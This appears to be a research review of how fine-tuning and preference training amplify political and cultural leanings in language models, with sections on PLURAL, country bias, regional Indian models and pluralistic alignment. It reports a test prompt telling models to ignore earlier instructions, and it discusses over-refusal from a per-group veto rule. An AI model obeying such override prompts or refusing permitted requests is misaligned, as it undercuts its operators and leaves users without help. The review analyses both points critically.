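The amplification score is positive when the model is more one-sided than its training data. If the first group supplied more than half of the training answers, the score is the agreement score minus that group's share. In the example, a share of 70 percent gives 0.8 − 0.7, or 0.1. If the first group supplied less than half, the score is its share minus the agreement score, so a share of 30 percent and an agreement score of 0.2 also give 0.1.

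#### Amplification on all five training paths

The researchers trained three base models with SFT alone and with SFT plus DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that has the model write several answers to the same question and rewards those that score better than the rest.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data had covered in different words. SFT alone and the paths that ended with DPO amplified it most, and SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified it least. The pattern remained when the researchers compared the full probabilities instead of counting only each model's most probable answer, and when they mixed in ordinary training tasks.

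On questions the training had not covered, the models still moved towards the group with more answers, though by less. They largely stopped moving once that group's share passed 70 percent.

When the models reasoned before answering, they amplified the leaning in the training data much less, but they still reproduced it. Their agreement scores stayed close to the mix in the data, so a 70 percent share led to a score of roughly 0.7.

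#### Undoing a leaning

Liu and colleagues also tried to rebalance one-sided models. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset worked from every starting point. DPO on balanced data had little effect, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. From some starting points, training paths that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mix of data.

*Value Drifts* also found that later training tends to preserve what SFT established. A developer who trains an unbalanced model on a balanced set of preferences may therefore change its leaning very little.

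The first stage also affected how easily a prompt could change a model's answers. The researchers told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Two-stage models that had started and finished with no clear leaning switched their answers on 58 percent of the relevant questions, compared with 2 percent for models that had leaned Republican at both stages and 14 percent for those that had leaned Democratic at both.

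#### Transfer to other models

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of larger models with opposite leanings, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets. The datasets covered common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics, and the questions included no explicit opinion questions. They then trained small models on the answers and gave the small models the original survey.

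In every combination tested, the small model trained on answers from the first group's model sided with that group more than the small model trained on answers from the other group's model did. This held even when the answers were solutions to mathematics problems. Because the comparison was between two small models with opposite teachers, it does not show how much of an ordinary model's leaning would pass to a model trained on its answers. But removing answers to political and cultural questions is not enough to make a model's remaining answers neutral training data.

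#### From American groups to countries

The calculation does not depend on the groups being American. If 70 percent of the example answers followed the American majority and 30 percent followed the Indian majority, the same training could produce a model that sided with the American majority more than 70 percent of the time. This is a prediction, because Liu and colleagues did not compare countries.

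Real data would also differ from the study's because it contains opinions from many countries, some in different languages. A model might learn to give one answer in Hindi and another in English instead of giving the larger group's answer in both. The study also left out every question on which the two groups' majorities agreed. Two countries may agree on many questions, so a strong leaning on the disputed ones could have only a modest effect on the average across a whole survey.

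### Why models mention Japan so often

Evidence on which countries models choose does not fit a simple tilt towards the West. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026, *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*) wrote 1,320 questions, such as "What is the role of neighbors?", and translated them into 23 other languages. They told eight models to answer briefly and choose a place themselves. Another model extracted the countries from the answers and was 98 percent accurate on a sample the researchers checked.

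Models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official. The share of such choices ranged from 43 percent for Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, to 78 percent for GPT-4o mini. With these countries excluded, Japan was the most mentioned country in five models and the United States in two, with a tie in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The title overstates the result somewhat. Much of Japan's lead comes from questions in English, where the United States is excluded from the comparison because English is its language. Still, models asked in English named Japan more often than the United States, 2,893 times to 2,028. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, each country led in 11. Japan tended to lead in widely used languages such as Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and the United States in languages with less text online, such as Hausa and Amharic.

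The ranking also varied by subject. The United States led on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. A model may cite Japan as an example of a distinctive custom for reasons that have little to do with whose values the model reflects.

#### Before and after SFT

To find out when the preference appeared, the researchers compared eight base models with their finished versions, using questions in English. Average mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341, and mentions of the United States from 299 to 343. But the base models gave no usable answer to an average of 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the finished models. Per 100 questions answered, mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26, while those of the United States fell from 28 to 26. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, while mentions of the United States rose in only four,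 even by raw count.

OLMo's developers also release the version from just after SFT, which allows a finer comparison. The table gives mentions per 100 questions answered for the base model, the post-SFT version and the finished model.

| Model | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 → 12 → 13 | 8 → 49 → 45 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5 → 28 → 17 | 19 → 30 → 29 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5 → 32 → 37 | 26 → 17 → 13 |
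| OLMo 3 7B Think | 5 → 37 → 34 | 26 → 17 → 26 |

Most of the change came with SFT, which fits *Value Drifts*. The country that gained most varied by model, so SFT does not push every model towards the same country. The finished models named more countries in total than the base models but spread their mentions less evenly.

The main weakness is that base models need a different prompt, since they continue text instead of following instructions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave them worked examples that named two countries, and discarded answers that only repeated one of the two. When they used the same prompt on three finished OLMo models, the preference for Japan and the United States remained, although the smaller models' answers were less stable. The prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. But nobody has identified the SFT examples that cause it, so it is still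 unclear why Japan gains.

### Following a custom or a personal preference

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested a choice closer to the advice people ask chatbots for. In each scenario, the model has to choose between following a local custom and allowing someone's conflicting personal preference. In one, a guest at an Ethiopian meal would rather use a separate portion than eat from the shared dish.

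Training after the web-text stage moved model families in different directions. Llama became much more willing to allow the personal preference, and Qwen slightly more willing. DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the custom, and Mistral changed more than DeepSeek. This training therefore did not always make these models more individualistic. The comparison covers only base and finished models, so it cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of preference data.

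The finished models also allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and followed the custom more often in East Asian, South Asian and Middle Eastern ones. This could reflect real differences in how strict customs are, or a stereotype that people in some regions have less room for choice.

Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about 63 of the scenarios. People agreed least when the scenario took place in their own country. A model that always follows the custom in scenarios set in India may therefore match outsiders' views of India better than the views of Indians, who disagree about when the custom applies.

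Llama was the most permissive model in the study's main test, but on the questions that the 200 people answered, it chose the custom more often than they did. It is therefore individualistic only in comparison with other models. Most of the models in the main test were small, with four to eight billion parameters, though larger ones showed similar patterns.

### Western and Chinese models

Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that the Western models they tested consistently put individual values such as "Autonomy" first, while the Chinese models favoured values about relationships, such as "Harmony". We would expect Chinese and Western models to differ if developers' own cultures shaped their models.

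Other measures show less of a divide. Luther and Brown's eight models included two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, yet as a group the models matched Chinese survey answers poorly even when told to represent China, though telling the models which country to represent moved seven of the eight closer to that country's answers. In *Whose Norms?*, the finished Qwen and DeepSeek models mostly followed the custom, as Kan and colleagues' result would suggest, but the French model Mistral was the most rigid of all. During training, Qwen had moved in the same direction as Llama, and DeepSeek in the opposite direction.

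*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) examined which text a model relies on when texts in two languages contradict each other. Both eastern and western models tended to favour Chinese texts and disregard Russian ones. Only the eastern models had a weak bias against English. Favouring Chinese texts is different from sharing the values of people in China, but the two groups of models were again more alike than their origins would suggest.

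In the study of country choices, Qwen, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, shows the clearest sign of its origin. In English, the three Qwen 2.5 models named China between 32 and 67 times before their later training and between 140 and 310 times after it. All three also named the United States less often after this training. Alibaba's training seems to have made China a more common example, although each model afterwards named Japan more often than China.

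## Training models on a wider range of values, and the dispute over the goal

Ordinary preference data contain few pairs of answers that take clearly different positions, and collecting such pairs from people in dozens of countries would be slow and expensive. Some researchers have therefore started from existing surveys of people's values and used language models to write the requests and answers.

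### PLURAL: from survey answers to training data

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. They released training data for 20 of these countries, including Brazil, China, Iceland, India and Zimbabwe. They made the data in four steps:

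1. They sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people should behave or what they should aim for. This removed questions about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as how often someone attends religious services.
2. They picked 100 respondents per country, matching its mix of sex, age and education.
3. A language model received one respondent's demographic details and answers to one group of questions. It wrote five requests for advice that this person might make, each with an answer the person should prefer and one they should reject.
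4. A language model expanded both answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply.

For an Indian man over 60, for example, the model wrote a request from a rice farmer whose government wants farmers to grow crops that need less water. The preferred answer is to switch crops for the sake of his neighbours and grandchildren, and the rejected answer is to stay true to his heritage.

The paper puts the total at about 500,000 comparisons. Its description implies somewhat fewer, since 2,000 people, 41 groups and five requests make 410,000.

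The respondents never saw these answers. Someone who told an interviewer that children should be obedient may not want a chatbot to tell other people's children to obey. The researchers checked 50 comparisons by hand and judged 98 percent of them faithful to the survey answers, but this check does not show which reply the respondent would have chosen. A few details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. All the text is in English, so the results may not carry over to people who write in Hindi or Japanese.

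Rewriting the survey answers as synthetic comparisons preserved most of the differences between countries. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89 percent of the time using the survey answers, and 78 percent of the time using the synthetic comparisons. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

### Testing PLURAL on a different framework

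The researchers used DPO to train a small Llama model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using about 18,000 comparisons for each country. The models could have done well on the survey used in training by memorising it, so the researchers tested them on GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE scores each society on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and gender egalitarianism.

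Each model answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini scored every answer from 1 to 7. The error is the average gap between model and country:

error = (1 ÷ 9) × sum over the nine dimensions of |model's average score − country's score|

The table gives the results for India.

| Training data | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| 5,000 comparisons written from invented Indian characters | 1.213 | −7.0% |
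| 5,000 comparisons from PLURAL | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All of PLURAL's Indian comparisons | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The real survey answers seem to add something that invented characters do not. The improvement was largest in India and smallest in Japan, at 15.7 percent. The 27.7 percent is a gain over the untrained model, although the abstract describes it as a gain over "strong baselines". Simply telling the model the user's country reduced the error by 1.4 to 6.3 percent, which could be due to chance. Training on Community Alignment, the preference dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected in five countries, helped moderately in India but not in Brazil. PLURAL reduced the error by 6 to 7 percent in two Qwen models, which the researchers tested only for Brazil.

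One weakness is the use of GPT-5 Mini as the judge, because it also wrote some of the training data and may have recognised its own way of expressing a value. Its scores agreed closely with those of two stronger models, but one of these, DeepSeek-v3.2, had also written training data. GLOBE is limited too, because it surveyed middle managers, who may not share the values of farmers or the unemployed.

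A more serious problem is that the five trained models were much alike. The average gap between two countries' GLOBE profiles was 0.494 points, but between two trained models it was only 0.089, or 18 percent as much. SFT on the preferred answers preserved up to 30 percent of the gap between countries. Some of the improvement is therefore probably a shift that all five models shared. India's profile is closer to the global average than Brazil's is, so a general shift towards that average would help more in India. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile would better show how much of the improvement is specific to India.

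#### What the human evaluators judged

The researchers also recruited 176 people online. Of these, 104 in India, Brazil and Japan compared PLURAL-trained models with the untrained one, and 72 in India and Brazil compared PLURAL-trained models with models trained on Community Alignment. Each person read two answers to each of ten dilemmas and chose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country.

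The PLURAL-trained model had a 66 percent chance of being preferred to the untrained one. The figure was 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the difference could be due to chance. PLURAL had a clear advantage over Community Alignment only in India (62 percent).

These percentages do not apply to ordinary requests, because the researchers picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. The evaluators were also unrepresentative. About three-quarters of those in India were under 30, and a similar share were men.

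Asking what is typical of a country lets a young man answer for people unlike himself, but it may also favour clichés. The researchers also asked which answer was closer to the evaluators' own values, but left those results out because they judged the sample too small to represent a country. The study therefore shows that people found the answers more typical, but not whether they would prefer to receive them.

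### When correcting a model for one country changes it for another

The PLURAL experiments trained a separate model for each country, so a change made for India could not affect anyone in Japan. If everyone uses the same model, a correction for one group can change the answers other groups receive. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, measured this with a single survey question that asks people how important God is in their life, from 1 to 10.

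The researchers asked models to answer as members of 63 demographic groups in the United States, Slovakia and China, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Each model answered 100 times per group. The error is the average distance the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of real answers, divided by nine, the largest possible distance. If everyone in a group answered 10 and the model always answered 7, the error would be 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33.

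The researchers then found the five groups that Bielik, a Polish model, represented worst, all of them American. They trained the model on these groups' answers to 236 survey questions unrelated to religion, then asked it the question about God again.

| Groups | Average change in error | Groups improved | Groups worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 targeted American groups | −16.8% | 5 | 0 |
| 12 other American groups | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
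| 23 Slovak groups | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| 23 Chinese groups | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |

Bielik's five worst groups were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards. The average change across the 58 untargeted groups was small enough to be due to chance, so a developer who checked only the overall average would have missed the damage.

Czolgowski and Iyasele relate the side effects to cultural distance, which they measure as the gap between countries' average answers (6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China). The error tended to rise more for groups at a greater distance from the American groups, with a correlation of 0.57. With only three countries, though, the correlation mostly reflects the difference between China and the other two. The Slovak groups did better than the untargeted Americans, even though those Americans were culturally closer to the target.

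The pattern is less clear in a second model, Qwen3-4B. When the researchers trained it on five Chinese groups, the error rose for four of them. It also rose by 27.6 percent for other Chinese groups and fell by 13.5 percent for Americans. The researchers suspect that earlier human feedback had taught Qwen to avoid low ratings of God's importance, but they did not test this. Both models gave higher ratings after training, which reduces the error for religious countries but increases it for a secular one. The direction in which a model's ratings shift may therefore predict the side effects better than cultural distance does.

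Training on many countries together may avoid some of this. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned each country's most common survey answers into short statements of its norms. During reinforcement learning, another model scored a reply +1 if it supported a relevant norm, −1 if it contradicted one and 0 if it did neither. A small model trained on nine countries at once matched the World Values Survey better than single-country models did for every country except Iraq. The norms came from the same survey, so this test is less independent than PLURAL's, which used GLOBE.

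The two results are compatible because Bielik's training included nothing to keep its Chinese answers from changing, while the nine-country model received a reward for each country. *CuMA* (2026), however, argues that conflicting values interfere with each other when one set of parameters has to hold them all, and proposes separate add-on parameters for different demographic groups.

### Regional models

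Many countries are building their own language models, partly in the hope that models trained locally will reflect local values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones and found that the Indian models were no closer to Indian values.

When the researchers asked the questions in English without naming a country, all the Indian models were farther from India on the Inglehart–Welzel map than the United States was. Under some other prompts, one Indian model, Sarvam-M, was closer to India than the United States was, but Mistral, the global model it was built from, was closer still.

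The researchers also used 94 questions on which Indian and American opinion differs. Three Indian models leaned towards American answers, and the other three towards neither country. One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern. Fifty-three percent of Indian respondents called it very or somewhat good, and 63 percent of Americans called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 percent, so it was further from Indian opinion than Americans were.

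Regional training sometimes removed knowledge as well. On questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether a guest may pass the salt with her left hand, Mistral was right 61 percent of the time. Sarvam-M, which was built on Mistral, was right 35 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The test had only 29 such questions, but three of the four Indian models with a known base model also did worse than that base on factual questions about India.

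In a writing experiment, 115 Indians wrote short pieces on subjects such as their favourite food, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. For foods and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza and Oprah Winfrey. When someone wrote about India's Independence Day, it suggested a barbecue, which Americans might have on theirs. When the researchers told the model that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but it still wrote phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

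Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues blame the training data. Most of the Indian models learned to follow instructions from examples machine-translated from English, or from collections far smaller than the web text they were meant to offset. The researchers did not retrain a model to test this, but their explanation fits the evidence that models learn about a culture mainly from large amounts of text in its language. The largest Indian model they tested had 24 billion parameters, so much larger ones now in development may do better. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) likewise treats fluency and cultural alignment as separate abilities.

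An Indian model that matched public opinion would give favourable answers about military rule about half the time. Researchers disagree about whether that would count as success, and more Indian data would not settle what the model should say.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could serve people whose values differ. Suppose a 22-year-old asks a chatbot whether to become an engineer, as her parents have decided, or a musician, as she would like.

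#### Presenting a range of reasonable answers

A model with "Overton pluralism" gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. The chatbot would explain why she might owe her parents obedience, why the choice might be hers alone, and what compromises other families have found. This works best if she is undecided, because it gives her views to consider without pushing her toward one.

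The main objection is that someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A generous threshold can give a weak view the same standing as a strong one, while a strict threshold can leave out a tradition with few followers. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, but concede that language models are bad at this.

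A user may just want advice rather than a range of perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the view that ordinary training already suits answers that present several perspectives, since long answers usually do so. But raters tend to like assertive answers, which discourages this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several defensible views.

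#### Adapting to the user

"Steerable pluralism" means that a model can answer faithfully from a perspective it is given. If the young woman says that duty to her family comes first, the chatbot reasons from that premise and helps her work out what duty requires. This best suits a user who has settled values and does not want to defend them every time she asks for help.

The objection is that a model may infer a user's values from their nationality. One Japanese evaluator in the PLURAL study wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity". Advice tuned to the Japanese average would not suit that evaluator.

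A developer can reduce the risk by having the model adapt to the values users state and ignore where they live. But many users don't state any and still get the default. The developer must also decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt, which is the same problem as deciding which answers are reasonable.

#### Matching a population

A model with "distributional pluralism" gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 percent of that population would tell the young woman to obey, the chatbot would tell her to obey in 60 percent of its replies. Researchers can use such a model, for example, to try out a survey before paying real respondents.

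If a model gives each opinion as often as a population holds it, the advice a user gets depends on chance. The same is true of a model trained to match the split among its raters. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a model matching a population would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that nobody can say which population a worldwide chatbot should match. They propose excluding unreasonable answers and not using this approach where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

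Current training moves models away from this goal. The researchers measured the distance between models' survey answers and those of real populations, both before and after alignment. A distance of 0 means an exact match. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the distance rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japan and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the United States. Both distances also rose for nearly all the other models, partly because the aligned models concentrated their answers on fewer options.

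### Local norms and universal standards

#### National averages and individuals

PLURAL's tests used national averages as the target. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that a model that defaults to the typical values of a user's country risks stereotyping, but add that ignoring national tendencies can obscure real differences. Values vary more within countries than between them, so a person's nationality is a weak guide to what they want. Still, a chatbot needs some default for users who reveal nothing about themselves, and one that suits 60 percent of local users would be better than one that suits 30 percent.

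That argument works only if the model readily adapts when a user turns out to be different, and training may make this harder. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments with American survey questions, models that had leaned the same way in both training stages rarely switched sides when told to. The reward in *CultureRL* might have a similar effect, because it penalises any reply that contradicts a country's most common answer. When asked whether a person who had cut off their family should still pay for the family's care in old age, its Iraqi model said yes and cited Iraqi values, though an Iraqi with an abusive father might need a different answer.

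#### Local majorities and local minorities

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that many of the values missing from Western-centred training are not "benign local color". Its examples include acceptance of wife-beating in some circumstances, support for the death penalty for leaving Islam, and caste segregation in housing and marriage. It argues that a model cannot be neutral on such matters, because it must either go along with the local majority or reject its view.

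The people these norms harm are local too. A gay man in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality belongs to its culture as much as his neighbours do, so a model that reflects the majority's values favours their views over his.

Supporters of pluralism reply that they never proposed unlimited deference. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* itself notes that Sorensen and colleagues allow for safety restrictions and for excluding unreasonable answers. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much to exclude.

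The claim that no middle position exists is also stronger for some questions than for others. Presenting wife-beating as one reasonable option among several already concedes a great deal to people who defend it. But a chatbot can explain both sides of the career question without wronging the young woman or her parents.

The rules people write for judging answers can contain the same conflict. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) has a rubric that fails an answer for touching on mainstream local taboos, and a separate check that fails an answer for treating one mainstream view as the only truth. Both might be hard to satisfy in an answer about homosexuality for a conservative country.

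PLURAL leaves the decision to others. If respondents said that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains arguments for that position. But the trained models' scores on gender egalitarianism hardly changed, perhaps because earlier safety training limited the effect of the new data.

#### A veto for every group

A developer could try to protect minorities by treating a reply as unsafe whenever any cultural group rejects it. Saakyan and colleagues warned that this could make models refuse too many requests. For example, if traditional users object to "follow your own wishes" and liberal users object to "obey your parents", a chatbot following this rule cannot recommend either.

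Under a veto, even infrequent objections add up. If each of four groups independently rejected 5 percent of replies, about 19 percent (1 − 0.95⁴) would be removed for everyone. Refusals can also do harm, and *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overcautious answers about health are dangerous.

The best argument for a veto is that missing a serious harm is usually worse than raising a false alarm. This supports a veto over instructions for violence, but not over career advice.

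There are also options between a veto and a simple average. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for combining the scores u₁ to uₙ that n people give a reply:

w = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) ÷ n)^(1 ÷ (1−α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the least satisfied person's score matters. At α = 1, it is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. The table uses invented scores from four people.

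| Reply | Scores | α = 0 | α = 1 | Very large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow your own wishes" | 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Explains both sides | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |

The average favours the reply that one person strongly dislikes, while α = 1 is enough to favour the other. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a similar point in general terms, criticising averaging for smoothing over legitimate differences but accepting that developers can design pooling to preserve disagreement and minority views.

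The formula assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and choosing α is a judgment about fairness. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varied the raters, the rating scale and the way of combining disagreements, and found that these choices changed the results of alignment.

#### Why one standard and not another

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* proposes that developers openly defend some commitments as non-pluralistic. Developers then need to justify their choice of commitments. They can't simply appeal to their own views or to what is common in rich countries, because critics of Western bias object to choosing values on those grounds. The paper mentions two alternatives that researchers have proposed: human rights and principles that people could reach through deliberation.

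Human rights have the advantage that governments in many regions have endorsed them and local minorities appeal to them, but they leave many questions open. Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes free choice of employment, so the young woman's parents may not force her to become an engineer. The article does not cover how much weight she should give their wishes, so a chatbot could adapt to her values on that question without breaching the standard.

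Cases are harder when a widely held local value conflicts with the standard itself. Suppose a woman asks whether she should give up her job so that an unemployed man can have it. A model bound by equal rights would answer that she has as much claim to the job as he does, while a model trained to match respondents who think men have more right to work would answer that she should give it up.
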